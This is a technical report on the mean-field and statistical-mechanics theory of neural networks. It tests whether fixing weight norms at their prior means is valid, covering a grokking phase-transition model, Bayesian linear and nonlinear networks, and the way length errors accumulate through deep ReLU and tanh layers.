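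As u grows, two new minima appear at overlaps of opposite sign and fall towards the height of the central one. When they reach it, some neurons move into them, which begins a mixed phase called GMFL-I (Gaussian mixture feature learning). The paper compares these aligned neurons to the first droplets in a vapor. Each aligned neuron reduces the error that drives alignment, just as condensation lowers the pressure that drives it. The aligned minima therefore stay level with the central one over a range of u, while the share of aligned neurons rises. In the last phase, GMFL-II, the central minimum is higher than the aligned ones and practically every neuron has specialized.

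The paper's second model, which learns addition modulo a prime P, shows the full sequence. With P = 401 and N = 1,000, the calculated mixed phase begins when σ² falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the remaining error drops by 30 per cent between those values. This calculation never replaces a norm with its mean, so any problem with that replacement is confined to the error-function network. The activation function is the square, and a Fourier transform splits the data term into separate products |w_k|²|v_k|², one for each frequency k, where w_k and v_k are the Fourier components of the weights on the two summands. No denominator couples the useful weights to the useless ones.

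### The experiment

Rubin and colleagues trained 200 error-function networks with N = 700, n = 3,000, d = 150 and σ_w² = 0.5, with at least four networks on each of 50 random data sets. They trained for 360,000 epochs and repeated the training at five noise levels, from σ² = 0.1 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05. They also trained networks scaled by β = 1/8, 1/2 and 2. The largest had 1,400 neurons and about 212 inputs.

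The theory puts the transition at u of about 30.2, or σ² = 0.18 for these networks. In the experiment, the learned cubic component begins to rise around this noise level, and it rises more sharply in larger networks. The paper also collects the overlaps of all neurons into histograms and compares the histograms' negative logarithm with the one-variable action, before and after the transition. It reports a good match that extends to rarer events in larger networks. Near the transition the outputs deviate from the theory, which the paper attributes to finite size.

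Averaging over all possible inputs removes the distinction between training and test data, so this theory describes the change in features but not the delay in generalization. A separate experiment tests for the delay with only 600 examples, a stronger cubic part (ε = −1.2) and lower noise (σ² = 0.05). Fifty networks were trained at each of three widths for seven million epochs. At N = 2,800 the histogram of overlaps has no aligned minima. Aligned minima appear as the width falls, and at N = 700 the test loss stays flat for a long time and then drops sharply.

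### Letting the norm vary

Once r can change, the action has to include the volume factor, which is r^((d−3)/2) for the d − 1 perpendicular components. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, make the corresponding point for wide networks in general: at mean-field scaling, the loss, the weight prior and the entropy of the neurons all contribute at the same order. For large d, the action is then d·ψ(α, r), with

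ψ = (α² + r)/(2σ_w²) − ½ ln r − (2u/π)F(α, r).

For each overlap, the most probable r makes the derivative of ψ with respect to r vanish:

1/(2σ_w²) − 1/(2r) = (2u/π) ∂F/∂r.

At α = 0, F is zero for every r, so the right-hand side vanishes, r = σ_w², and the replacement is exact. At any other overlap, as long as some error remains, F falls as r grows, so the right-hand side is negative and r must be smaller than σ_w².

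Rubin and colleagues do not solve this equation, so the numbers that follow are an independent check of their step and not results from their paper. The check needs b and c. Before the transition, c stays at −0.3 in the scaling limit, and b solves

b · [1 + 0.0728/(σ²(1 − ub²/π))] = 1, with u = 0.98/σ⁴.

The constants come from the experiment's settings, with σ_a² = 8/700. At σ² = 0.18 the solution is b = 0.294, so the network has learned about 70 per cent of the linear part. One entry of the published kernel matrix must first be corrected from 2q² to 4q², the value given by the paper's own integrals, where q is the overlap. With this correction and the norm fixed at σ_w², the transition is at u = 30.7, within 2 per cent of the published value. With 2q² it would be near 23, so the misprint probably did not affect the published calculation.

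The table keeps b = 0.294 and c = −0.3 and shows the action per unit of d minus its value at α = 0. Where this difference is negative, that overlap is more probable than α = 0.

| Overlap α | Most probable r | Height with r fixed at 0.5 | Height with r free | Factor missing from the probability at d = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.0075 | 0.0067 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.009 | −0.009 | 15 |
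| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.003 | −0.078 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.051 | −0.097 | 5 billion |

A neuron with an overlap of 1 is most likely to have a perpendicular squared norm of 0.22, less than half the value the replacement gives. The norm still concentrates, but the data term tilts its distribution and moves the center to a value that depends on α.

The heights in the last row differ by 0.149. That is a small correction to ψ, whose individual terms are of order 1, but which minimum dominates depends on differences of a few hundredths. Multiplying 0.149 by d and exponentiating gives the factor of five billion.

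### What moves and what stays

With the norm free, the aligned minimum at σ² = 0.18 lies far below the central one. The network could not remain in that state, because neurons would already have moved into the aligned minimum and reduced b and c. The transition must therefore happen at higher noise. Solving for the point where the minima are level, with b recalculated at each noise level, gives:

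| At the transition | r fixed at σ_w² | r free |
|---|---|---|
| Noise σ² | 0.179 | 0.217 |
| Effective interaction u | 30.7 | 20.8 |
| Overlap of the aligned minimum | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Perpendicular squared norm there | 0.50 (assumed) | 0.30 |
| Barrier between the minima, per unit of d | 0.010 | 0.013 |

The critical interaction is about a third lower. Since only n/σ² matters, this is equivalent to needing about 18 per cent fewer examples at a fixed noise level. At σ² = 0.217 the one-variable action has no aligned minimum and only rises from α = 0.

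A neuron at the new minimum has a perpendicular squared norm of 0.30 instead of 0.50. This lowers its log-probability under the prior by 0.055 per unit of d, which makes it thousands of times less likely at d = 150. But the smaller norm improves the data term by 0.109, about twice the prior penalty.

The aligned minimum hardly moves at the transition, but this is partly a coincidence, because the two curves are compared at different noise levels. At σ² = 0.18, with the same b and c in both, the minimum moves from α = 0.71 to 0.92. The paper places it "roughly" at 1. In the one-variable action it approaches 1 only at lower noise. At σ² = 0.15, if c is still −0.3, it is near 0.85 when the two minima are equally deep.

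Several of the paper's conclusions do not depend on the replacement. Without it, a barrier still separates the minima, so the transition is still first-order. Positive and negative overlaps are still symmetric, and the linear part still helps the network learn the cubic one by the same mechanism. The Gaussian phase is also almost unaffected, because r differs from σ_w² by an amount proportional to α² and the resulting change in the action is proportional to α⁴. At σ² = 0.18, a typical overlap is about 0.14, and a neuron with that overlap becomes only 1 per cent more probable when r is free.

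The shift from 0.179 to 0.217 persists at infinite size, because u, b, c and σ_w² all keep their values in the scaling limit used by Rubin and colleagues, and so ψ does too. They state that the one-variable action holds in this limit, and that the distribution is then exactly a mixture of Gaussians centered on its minima. The three approximations listed in their appendix on scaling do become exact in the limit. But replacing the norm by its mean is a fourth approximation, which they do not list there, and it becomes exact only at α = 0.

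### Whether the experiment could tell the difference

A transition at σ² = 0.217 could be consistent with the experiments, even though the networks appear to start learning the cubic part around σ² = 0.18. The noise levels were 0.05 apart, and only one of them, σ² = 0.2, lies between the two predictions. At this noise level, a very large network would have no aligned neurons if r were fixed, but would be just inside the mixed phase if r were free. In the second case, solving for b, c and the share of aligned neurons together gives about 0.5 per cent aligned, or four neurons out of 700. They would supply only 3 per cent of the cubic part and change b by about 2 per cent, so on a plot of the network's output, learning would appear to start at a lower noise level than it did.

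The histograms are a more sensitive test. Two hundred networks of 700 neurons provide 140,000 overlaps, enough to detect events with probabilities down to about e^(−12). At σ² = 0.25, before either predicted transition, the probability density at α = 1 relative to its peak is e^(−36) with r fixed and e^(−24) with r free, both too small to produce a single neuron. At α = 0.5, the values are e^(−5.6) and e^(−3.8), a factor of six apart, and even the smaller one implies dozens of neurons in a window of width 0.05.

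So the reported match bears on the replacement at intermediate overlaps. How strongly it does so depends on how well b is known, because an error of 3 per cent in b would shift the one-variable curve at α = 0.5 as much as letting the norm vary does. Both curves come from the same two-variable action, and the correct way to obtain the distribution of α from it is to integrate over r rather than fix it. If precise histograms favored the curve with r fixed, it would probably be because another error, for example in b or in the decoupling of the layers, offset the error from fixing r.

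After the transition, the heights of the minima are weaker evidence about which action is correct. In the mixed phase, the error adjusts until the aligned minima are nearly level with the central one, whichever action is correct. An action that undervalues alignment will therefore still predict two side peaks of about the observed height, but with a somewhat larger b or c and a different share of aligned neurons. The finite probability of large overlaps that Rubin and colleagues observe after the transition is good evidence for a mixed phase, but it does not show that the perpendicular norm of the aligned neurons is 0.5.

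Near the transition, the two-variable action predicts that aligned neurons have r = 0.30 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, while the replacement assigns them 0.50. Measuring the norms of a handful of aligned neurons would be enough to decide between these predictions. The published figures show overlaps, outputs and losses but not norms, although the norms could be computed from the same trained weights.

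### Later work by the same group

Two later works by members of the group return to the step. The 2025 review by Ringel and colleagues defends it for a milder scaling, in which the readout weights are small but do not shrink as fast as in the full mean-field limit. They argue that |w|² has negligible fluctuations because it is a sum over many components, and they check afterwards that no single direction dominates the sum. The check succeeds because a typical neuron's overlap stays small in this regime, where a calculation with r free would also succeed. They also trained error-function networks with 50 inputs per neuron on a target with a weak cubic part. These networks amplified the target direction and learned the target about as well as linear ones do.

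The review reports that the check fails for full mean-field scaling, which the grokking theory uses. The component along w* then contributes as much to |w|² as all the others combined. Ringel and colleagues conclude that only the part of the norm perpendicular to the target can be assumed to self-average. They suggest approximating |w|² by (S − 1)/S + (w·w*)², where S is the number of inputs to a neuron and the prior mean of |w|² is 1. The grokking paper makes the same replacement, which keeps the overlap as a variable but leaves r at its prior value.

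The paper has a result for its linear network that seems to justify this value, but it does not carry over to the network that groks. In the linear network, the self-consistent equations leave the variance of every perpendicular weight at its prior value, 1/S. This is because a linear neuron's response to the target depends on w only through w·w*, so the data term does not contain r, ∂F/∂r is zero, and r = σ_w² at every overlap. In the network that groks, the error function introduces the denominator 1 + 2|w|², which makes the data term depend on r.

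In their 2025 work on scaling, Rubin and colleagues take the step again, this time for an error-function network that learns a purely cubic target. They want the probability that a random network happens to align with the target, because this determines how many examples learning requires. Assuming that the perpendicular components fluctuate weakly, they replace 1 + 2|w|² by 3 + 2α² (the prior variance σ_w² is now 1). The resulting action is d/2 times

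α² − K[α²/(3 + 2α²)]³,

where K measures how strongly the calculation favors aligned networks. With r fixed, the aligned minimum becomes level with the central one at K = 81 and α = 1.73. Freeing r, as in the earlier check, lowers these values to K = 55 and α = 1.47, and the perpendicular squared norm at the minimum is 0.26 instead of 1.

The error may matter little here, because the main prediction is that the number of examples grows in proportion to d, and changing K from one constant to another does not affect that proportionality. But the paper also compares the calculated distribution of overlaps with that of trained networks and reports a good match, and this comparison does depend on the constants.

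Vaintrob and Hänni come closest to a rigorous argument for giving the perpendicular weights their prior distribution. They keep each neuron's components in the few directions that the data strongly shape, replace the rest with fresh draws from the prior, and prove that this barely changes the network's output on any input. Their theorem concerns which targets a network can learn from a number of examples polynomial in d. It allows polynomial slack in the accuracy, the width and the sample size, so it would still hold if the transition shifted by 20 per cent.

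## Solving for the norm when the data move it

A theorist can keep a norm as an order parameter instead of fixing it at its prior mean, include its volume factor in the action, and minimize the action over the norm and the other unknowns together. The resulting equation must be solved numerically for the grokking network, but for a linear network it is quadratic and the whole calculation fits on a page.

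### A norm that obeys a quadratic equation

Take one hidden layer with no activation function and divide the output by √N:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ a_i (w_i·x), summed over i = 1, …, N.

The hidden weights have their usual prior, and each readout weight a_i is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ_a². The relevant norm is now that of the readout vector a, which we measure by s = |a|²/N. Under the prior, s has mean σ_a² and relative standard deviation √(2/N), which is 10 per cent at N = 200.

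For fixed readout weights a, the outputs at different inputs are jointly Gaussian, because they are linear combinations of the Gaussian hidden weights. Their covariance is s·K(x,x′), with K(x,x′) = σ_w² x·x′/d. The readout weights therefore affect the distribution of outputs only through s.

Suppose now that the network must reproduce P training labels exactly. Let y be the vector of labels and K the P × P matrix of K(x,x′) for the training inputs. This matrix must be invertible, so P can be at most d. Two numbers summarize the data: t = P/N, the number of examples per neuron, and ρ = yᵀK⁻¹y/P, the size of the labels relative to the kernel. Labels drawn from the prior would have ρ near σ_a².

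The posterior density of s is proportional to the product of two factors:

- the prior density, s^(N/2−1) · e^(−Ns/(2σ_a²));
- the Gaussian density of the labels given s, which is proportional to s^(−P/2) · e^(−Pρ/(2s)).

For large N, the negative logarithm of the product, divided by N, is

ψ(s) = s/(2σ_a²) − ½(1−t) ln s + tρ/(2s).

Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by 2s² gives

s²/σ_a² − (1−t)s − tρ = 0.

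As t tends to 0, the positive solution tends to σ_a². This is the usual infinite-width limit, in which the number of examples stays fixed while the number of neurons grows, and the replacement is correct in this limit. With as many examples as neurons, ρ = 4 and σ_a = 1, the equation becomes s² = 4, so s = 2. This lies between the value given by the prior alone, s = 1, and the value given by the labels alone, s = ρ = 4.

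The norm concentrates in both cases. At s = 2 the curvature of ψ is 1/2, so the standard deviation of s is √(2/N), or 0.1 at N = 200. This is 5 per cent of the new value, which is half the relative spread under the prior. But the new value is ten prior standard deviations above the old one, and the prior probability of a norm this large is of order e^(−31).

| Examples per neuron, t | s when ρ = 4 | s when ρ = 1/4 | Relative standard deviation of s at N = 200, for ρ = 4 and ρ = 1/4 |
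|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 9.7% and 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 0.93 | 8.0% and 10.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.68 | 5.9% and 10.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.0% and 10.0% |
| 10 | 3.26 | 0.27 | 2.5% and 3.2% |

When t > 0, s equals σ_a² only if ρ also equals σ_a². So outside the infinite-width limit, the prior mean is the right value only when the labels are about as large as the prior predicts.

Without noise, the average prediction for a new input does not depend on s, because a constant factor in the kernel cancels out. The variance of the prediction across the posterior is proportional to s. In the example with s = 2, a theory that fixed s at 1 would get the average prediction right but underestimate the variance by a factor of two. It would also underestimate the expected test error of a single network drawn from the posterior, which is the squared error of the average prediction plus this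 variance.

### Why the readout norm moves and the hidden norms barely do

This quadratic equation is the one-layer case of a result by Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*. They integrate out the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and find that each integration multiplies the kernel of the remaining network by a number. For L hidden layers of equal width and the same prior variance σ² for all weights, the total factor is u^L, where

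1 − u/σ² = t(1 − ρ/u^L).

With L = 1 and u = s, this reduces to the earlier quadratic equation. The derivation assumes linear neurons, weights at equilibrium, and N, d and P all growing in fixed proportion. The noise-free form also requires fewer examples than input dimensions, but assumes nothing else about the inputs or labels.

Li and Sompolinsky also find that the variances of the hidden weights keep their prior values to leading order. The P examples add terms of order N to the action, which is enough to shift a sum over N readout weights. But the hidden layer has on the order of N² weights, so the same terms change their total squared norm by only a fraction of order 1/N. One can therefore safely fix the hidden norms in this network at their prior values, but not the readout norm.

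The hidden layer still learns something. In the noise-free network, the average similarity matrix of the hidden activations gains a term proportional to yyᵀ/N. Each entry is tiny, but together the entries follow the pattern of the labels. When the training inputs are orthogonal and scaled so that K is the identity matrix, with t = 1, ρ = 4 and σ = 1 as before, the label-weighted sum of the inputs can be scaled so that a hidden neuron's mean squared response to it is 1 under the prior. Under the posterior, that response is 3. This is only one direction among at least 200, so the squared norm of the neuron's weight vector changes by less than 1 per cent.

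The scaling of the grokking network instead makes the data term in each neuron's action of order d, comparable to the prior term for that neuron's d weights. Because of the error function, this data term affects the perpendicular norm.

### Nonlinear networks

Li and Sompolinsky extended the formula to the ReLU activation, max(0, z), by replacing K with the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network. Their justification is heuristic and relies on the fact that multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. They tested the result on synthetic data and on distinguishing the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST. With one hidden layer, it predicted the test error well even with about ten examples per neuron. It stayed reasonably accurate up to about five layers. It failed when the number of examples approached the number of weights, where the measured error has a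 peak that the formula does not predict.

Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, gave a more general derivation. For one hidden layer and an activation function with zero average, such as the error function, they obtain the same quadratic equation, with the infinite-width kernel of the nonlinear network in place of K. Their derivation requires a weighted sum of one neuron's activations over the P training examples to be Gaussian, although the individual activations are not. A central limit theorem for correlated variables guarantees this if the neuron's pre-activations for different examples are only weakly correlated. Some weightings don't meet the theorem's conditions, and they assume that these contribute negligibly. They conjecture that their result is exact for one hidden layer in the limit of large P and N, but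 call it approximate for deeper networks.

Their solution gives a simple test of whether a finite network should outperform an infinitely wide one. In this report's notation, it should if ρ is below σ_a², because the data then shrink the readout norm, which reduces the variance of the predictions. They trained networks with error-function activations on grayscale CIFAR-10 images and on MNIST, and the test error rose or fell with width as predicted.

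For small σ_a, the quadratic equation gives s ≈ σ_a√(tρ), so reducing σ_a² by a factor of 100 reduces the variance of the predictions only by a factor of 10. A theory with the norm fixed at its prior mean would predict a factor of 100. In the experiments, a stronger penalty on the readout weights lowered the test error at every width and, for one hidden layer, eventually removed the dependence on width. Both effects follow from the variance becoming small, so they support the theory but don't test the square-root law.

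For linear networks, no limit is necessary. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* proves that the joint prior of the outputs is a mixture of Gaussians for any finite N and P, and derives a formula for the posterior under squared error. In the one-layer example, the mixing variable is s. The outputs are Gaussian with a random variance that follows a chi-squared distribution, so their tails are lighter than those of a Student distribution. Pacelli and colleagues relate their result to Student's t-processes, but the Student form appears in the Fourier variables conjugate to the outputs.

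*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026), by Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, including Pacelli, argues that neither earlier paper justified reducing a deep nonlinear network to a few numbers. It instead explicitly assumes that fluctuations in a nonlinear network act as they do in a linear one. In a linear network, a layer's squared response to any fixed weighted combination of the training examples, divided by its average given the layer below, follows a chi-squared distribution divided by N. Under the assumption, each layer of the nonlinear network contributes an independent factor q with prior mean 1 and variance 2/N, and the product of these factors multiplies the infinite-width kernel. The rate function of q is ½(q − 1 − ln q), the same as that of a squared norm.

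They note that the posterior value of q is generally not 1 and so lies far in the tail of the prior, which means the approximation has to describe rare events correctly as well as typical ones. To test this, they sampled untrained networks with as many examples as neurons per layer, using tilted distributions to reach the tails. The measured rate function was lopsided, as the assumption predicts, and far from the parabola that a Gaussian approximation gives. Error-function networks with three or five layers matched the prediction closely, though very large values were slightly rarer than predicted. ReLU networks deviated more, and in the opposite direction.

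They then compared the theory with networks sampled from the posterior, mostly with 200 neurons per layer. The tasks were MNIST zeros against ones, CIFAR-10 cars against planes, and a synthetic linear rule. On average across these tasks, the theory explained between 95 and 99 per cent of the difference between finite and infinitely wide networks. With several outputs, the single factor becomes a matrix. For the ten classes of FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, this matrix has 55 independent entries, far fewer than in theories that solve for a full P × P kernel at each layer.

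The shift can be much larger under mean-field scaling. Dividing the output by N instead of √N multiplies ρ by N, so the example with N = P = 200 and ρ = 4 has s = √800, about 28 times the prior mean. Baglioni and colleagues describe a network with four hidden ReLU layers of 4,000 neurons each, trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, in which the product of the factors is 238.5. The layers have the same width and the data term depends only on the product, so the four factors must be equal. Each is about 3.9, whereas under the prior it would be within a few per cent of 1.

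### Weights on a sphere

Some theories fix the norm from the start by placing the weights on a sphere. The best-known example is Elizabeth Gardner's 1988 work on the perceptron, a single neuron that classifies an input x by the sign of w·x. She calculated what fraction of a sphere of weight vectors classifies every training example correctly with a given margin. For random examples and zero margin, this fraction reaches zero at two examples per weight.

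Under a Gaussian prior, the direction of w is uniform and independent of its length. If the margin is zero, only the direction affects the classification, so the data do not change the distribution of lengths, and the Gaussian and spherical ensembles give the same results in any dimension. A longer weight vector satisfies a positive margin more easily, so the data then shift the Gaussian distribution towards greater lengths. If the margin equals one standard deviation of w·x under the prior, one example for every ten weights is enough to raise the squared norm of Gaussian weights by roughly 15 per cent, while the norm of spherical weights stays fixed.

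In the readout example, constraining a to the sphere |a|² = N fixes s = 1 for any data. Gaussian readout weights with σ_a = 1 give s = 2 when t = 1 and ρ = 4. The two ensembles look alike before training, but on these data the variances of their predictions differ by a factor of two. They agree as t tends to 0 or when ρ = 1.

They can also agree on other data if the theorist chooses the Gaussian variance to suit. Solving the quadratic equation for σ_a² gives

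σ_a² = s²/[(1−t)s + tρ],

so Gaussian weights with variance 1/4 reproduce the sphere s = 1 when t = 1 and ρ = 4. This is the same equivalence that physicists use when they describe a gas either at fixed energy or at the temperature that gives this energy on average. It can fail. With more examples than neurons, the data keep the norm finite even if the prior is flat. At t = 2 and ρ = 4, s approaches 8 as σ_a grows without limit, so no Gaussian prior corresponds to a sphere with s = 10. Another failure occurs when the Gaussian ensemble jumps between two separate norms, because it then skips the spheres in between.

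Replacing a norm by its prior mean gives the correct theory of a different network, in which the norm is fixed at that value during training. For example, the one-variable action of Rubin and colleagues would be correct for a network in which the perpendicular part of every hidden weight vector were kept at length σ_w.

### Several solutions at once

The noise-free equations have a single positive solution, but noise can produce two. Take a linear network with two hidden layers and one training example. The output has variance q_1q_2v, where v is its average variance under the prior and q_1 and q_2 are independent factors with prior mean 1. Let the noise have variance 100v and let the label be 50.7√(Nv). A label this large relative to the prior is normal under mean-field scaling, in which the prior outputs shrink as the network widens and the labels do not. The action is lowest when q_1 =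 q_2 = q, and per neuron it is then

q − ln q + 2569/(2(100 + q²)).

The function of q has two equally deep minima, at 1.7 and 6.0. The average output is 3 per cent of the label in networks at the lower value and 26 per cent at the higher one. The two states compete because the layers multiply each other, so increasing one factor improves the fit much more if the other is already large.

q concentrates around each minimum as N grows. If a network is equally likely to be near either minimum, the average of q over all networks is about 3.9, close to the maximum between the minima at 3.5. With N = 1000, the probability density there is about e^(−37) times its peak value, so almost no network has a norm near the average.

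A small change in the data can upset this balance. At N = 1000, increasing the label by 1 per cent makes the higher minimum more probable by a factor of more than 10²⁵. In a large network at equilibrium, one solution therefore usually dominates, except very close to a transition or when a symmetry makes several solutions equally probable. Such symmetric solutions have the same norms. For instance, reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves both norms unchanged.

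However, training may not reach equilibrium. Baglioni and colleagues found a case in ReLU networks with six or more hidden layers, trained on the car and plane images with 2.5 examples per neuron and little noise. The training and test errors settled on a plateau that agreed with the theory, sometimes for millions of steps, and then dropped to a lower level that the theory does not predict. Four sampling algorithms gave consistent results, and the drop became more pronounced in larger networks. The solution for q describes only the plateau, and averaging over a whole run would mix the two states.

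Neurons within one network can also have different norms, as in the mixed phase of the grokking theory. When the norm is free, aligned neurons near the transition have a total squared norm of about 0.83 and the others about 0.5. If one neuron in ten is aligned, the average over the layer is 0.53. This average is reproducible from one network to the next, but it is not the typical value for either group.

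### How the data tilt each neuron's distribution

Vaintrob and Hänni describe how the posterior of a network with mean-field scaling and any fixed depth approaches a mixture of self-consistent solutions as the width grows. Within one solution, any fixed number of neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from the same distribution. If there is only one solution, averages over a layer converge to constants.

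The distribution of a neuron within a solution is its prior distribution times e^(−g), where g depends on the data. For a hidden layer, the prior is a Gaussian with the kernel of the trained layer below, and g is the sum of a linear and a quadratic function of the neuron's activations on the training inputs. The coefficients in g depend on the network's remaining error and on the other layers, both of which depend on g, so all of them have to be solved for together. The average norm moves unless g happens to leave it unchanged.

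They use this description to determine which functions a very wide network can learn. They measure difficulty by the reduced entropy, −(1/N) times the logarithm of the prior probability that a random network achieves a given accuracy, which gives the improbability of an accurate network per neuron. For inputs with d entries of ±1, they prove that four conditions are equivalent: an infinitely wide network can learn the target from a number of examples polynomial in d, a network of polynomial width can do the same, a network of polynomial width with weights of polynomial size can compute the target, and the reduced entropy is polynomial in d. The theorem covers smooth enough, bounded activation functions and networks at equilibrium, and does not show that ordinary training finds these solutions.

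The proof replaces a neuron's components in many directions with fresh draws from the prior, which is safe only if the data affect those directions weakly. Suppose the prior variance in each of these directions is at most λ, and c is the average size of the gradient of g along them. The replacement then changes the average of a bounded function of the neuron's response to one input by at most c√λ, provided the function's slope is at most 1. Vaintrob and Hänni apply this only above the first layer, whose weights they copy unchanged. For the 149 perpendicular input weights of an aligned neuron in the grokking network, √λ is 0.058 and c is about 110, so the bound would be 6.3. An activation between −1 and 1 can't change by more than 2, so the bound doesn't justify redrawing those weights from the prior.

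## How small errors build up through many layers

Before training, the weights follow the prior, so training data have not yet affected their norms. Even then, a deep network is a harder case than a shallow one, because its mean-field theory replaces a squared length with its mean at every layer, and each layer takes the previous layer's result as its input. An error of a few per cent in one layer can shrink or grow over the following layers, depending on the activation function, the connections between layers and the ratio of depth to width.

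### The length recursion

Take a network with L hidden layers of N neurons each. Its weights have variance σ_w²/N, and its biases, constants added to the pre-activations, have variance σ_b². Given the activations of layer l−1, the pre-activations in layer l are independent Gaussians with a common variance q_l. This variance is σ_w² times the squared length of the activations below, divided by N, plus σ_b²:

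q_l = σ_w² · (1/N)[φ(√q_{l−1} z_1)² + … + φ(√q_{l−1} z_N)²] + σ_b²,

where z_1, …, z_N are independent standard Gaussians. The equation is exact, and q_l is random because the z_j are. The law of large numbers enters in the next step, which replaces the average over N neurons by its expected value:

q_l = σ_w² · E[φ(√q_{l−1} z)²] + σ_b².

Now q_{l−1} determines q_l, and a theorist can follow an input through any number of layers with one number per layer.

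*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) gave the recursion its modern form. In its simulations, individual networks with 1,000 tanh neurons per layer followed the prediction closely. The length often settled at a fixed value within 4 layers, while the correlation between two inputs took about 20. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) used the same theory to predict how deep a network can be before training fails. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained successfully as long as their depth did not greatly exceed the number of layers over which the correlation between two inputs settles.

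In *Statistical Neurodynamics of Deep Networks*, Amari, Karakida and Oizumi (2018) trace the method to work on randomly connected networks by Rozonoer in 1969 and by Amari from 1970. They derive the same recursion and explicitly invoke the law of large numbers. They also describe a contradiction when width and depth are both infinite. The theory then predicts that the distance between any two inputs converges to the same constant, so a continuous curve of inputs would become a set of points that are all the same distance apart. No finite network can do this, and they expect finite-size effects to explain the discrepancy.

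### Errors that fade

The length map is the function that takes q_{l−1} to q_l. Near its fixed point, each layer multiplies a small error in q_{l−1} by the map's slope. Schoenholz and colleagues show that such errors decay exponentially with depth when the slope is below 1.

The error function allows an explicit check, because E[erf(√q z)²] = (2/π) arcsin(2q/(1+2q)). With σ_w² = 2 and no biases, the fixed point is q = 0.88 and the slope there is 0.43, so a 10 per cent error in one layer shrinks to about 0.35 per cent four layers later.

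Every layer also adds a new random error, here with a relative variance of 0.60/N. Because earlier errors shrink at each layer, the total relative variance settles at 0.60/[(1 − 0.43²)N] ≈ 0.74/N. At N = 1000, the relative standard deviation of q_l is 2.7 per cent whether the network has ten layers or a thousand, so for this network the replacement is as accurate in the last layer as in the first few.

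This protection can disappear at criticality, the choice of σ_w² and σ_b² that theorists usually recommend for deep networks so that signals neither grow nor shrink exponentially with depth. For tanh, *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) obtains criticality with σ_w² = 1 and no biases. The fixed point is then zero, q_l approaches it slowly, like 1/(2l), and the slope approaches 1. The relative variance of q_l grows like (2/3)l/N instead of levelling off.

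### A product of random factors

The ReLU activation, max(0, z), never corrects an error in length. Doubling its input doubles its output, so with no biases the exact equation becomes

q_{l+1} = q_l · F_l, with F_l = (σ_w²/N)[max(0, z_1)² + … + max(0, z_N)²].

Only positive values of the Gaussian z contribute to max(0, z)², so it has mean 1/2, and its square has mean 3/2. Setting σ_w² = 2 gives F_l a mean of exactly 1, which is why practitioners use this value. The variance of F_l is then (4/N)(3/2 − 1/4) = 5/N. In a linear network with σ_w² = 1, F_l is (z_1² + … + z_N²)/N. This has the same distribution as the squared norm of a single weight vector, so its variance is 2/N by the chi-squared calculation.

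The factors of different layers are independent. The squared length at the end is therefore a product of L independent factors, with mean 1 in units of its starting value, and its second moment is

(1 + 5/N)^L ≈ exp(5L/N).

For N = 1000 and L = 10, the second moment is 1.05. The relative variance is 5 per cent and the standard deviation is 23 per cent, although the standard deviation of each factor is only 7 per cent. For N = 100 and L = 100, the second moment is 131.

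| Width N | Hidden layers L | Second moment of the squared length | Median, relative to the mean | Networks above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 10 | 1.05 | 98% | 46% |
| 1000 | 100 | 1.65 | 78% | 36% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.63 | 78% | 36% |
| 100 | 100 | 131 | 8% | 13% |

The two middle rows nearly agree because only the ratio L/N matters to leading order. Hanin calls this ratio the effective depth of the network. If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/N over the layers replaces L/N, so a single layer of 10 neurons contributes as much variation as 100 layers of 1,000 neurons each.

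### Why the mean describes a rare network

The logarithm of the squared length is a sum of L independent terms, log F_l. By the central limit theorem, this sum is nearly Gaussian when L is large, so the squared length is nearly log-normal. Each term has a variance of about 5/N and a mean of about −5/(2N). The mean is negative because the logarithm curves downward, so multiplying by 0.8 lowers the logarithm more than multiplying by 1.2 raises it. With β = 5L/N, the sum has a mean of about −β/2 and a variance of about β.

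The median squared length is therefore e^(−β/2) times the mean, or 8 per cent of it when β = 5. The mean stays at 1 because a few networks have very long activations. At β = 5, the 1.3 per cent of networks whose squared length is more than 12 times the mean contribute half of it. The length recursion correctly predicts the average over all networks, but almost no individual network has a squared length close to that average. This gap again arises because the average of the logarithm, here −2.5, is lower than the logarithm of the average, here 0.

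The second moment is even harder to observe. At β = 5, half of it comes from about one network in 250,000, so a simulation of several thousand networks would usually greatly underestimate the variance. Comparing medians or logarithms with the theory is more reliable.

In *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, Hanin and Nica (2018) proved the log-normal law for networks whose depth and width grow together. They find the second moment by counting pairs of paths through the network. In a layer of N neurons, two random paths pass through the same neuron with probability 1/N. With ReLU activations, a pair that shares a neuron counts six times as much as a pair that doesn't, so each layer multiplies the second moment by 1 + 5/N.

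The theorem also covers many non-Gaussian weights. Apart from its mean and variance, the weight distribution affects β only through its fourth moment in the first layer, and this correction is negligible in deep networks. Weights drawn uniformly from an interval have a less variable squared norm than Gaussian weights, but deep networks with either kind accumulate nearly the same variation. Making each neuron's weight norm more nearly constant barely reduces this variation, because it comes from the N neurons of each layer, which respond differently to the same input even if their weight vectors are equally long.

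The order of the limits matters for the same reason. If the width goes to infinity first, every factor becomes 1, and so does the product. If the depth goes to infinity at fixed width, the negative means of the factors' logarithms add up, so the squared length tends to zero in almost every network, although its average remains 1.

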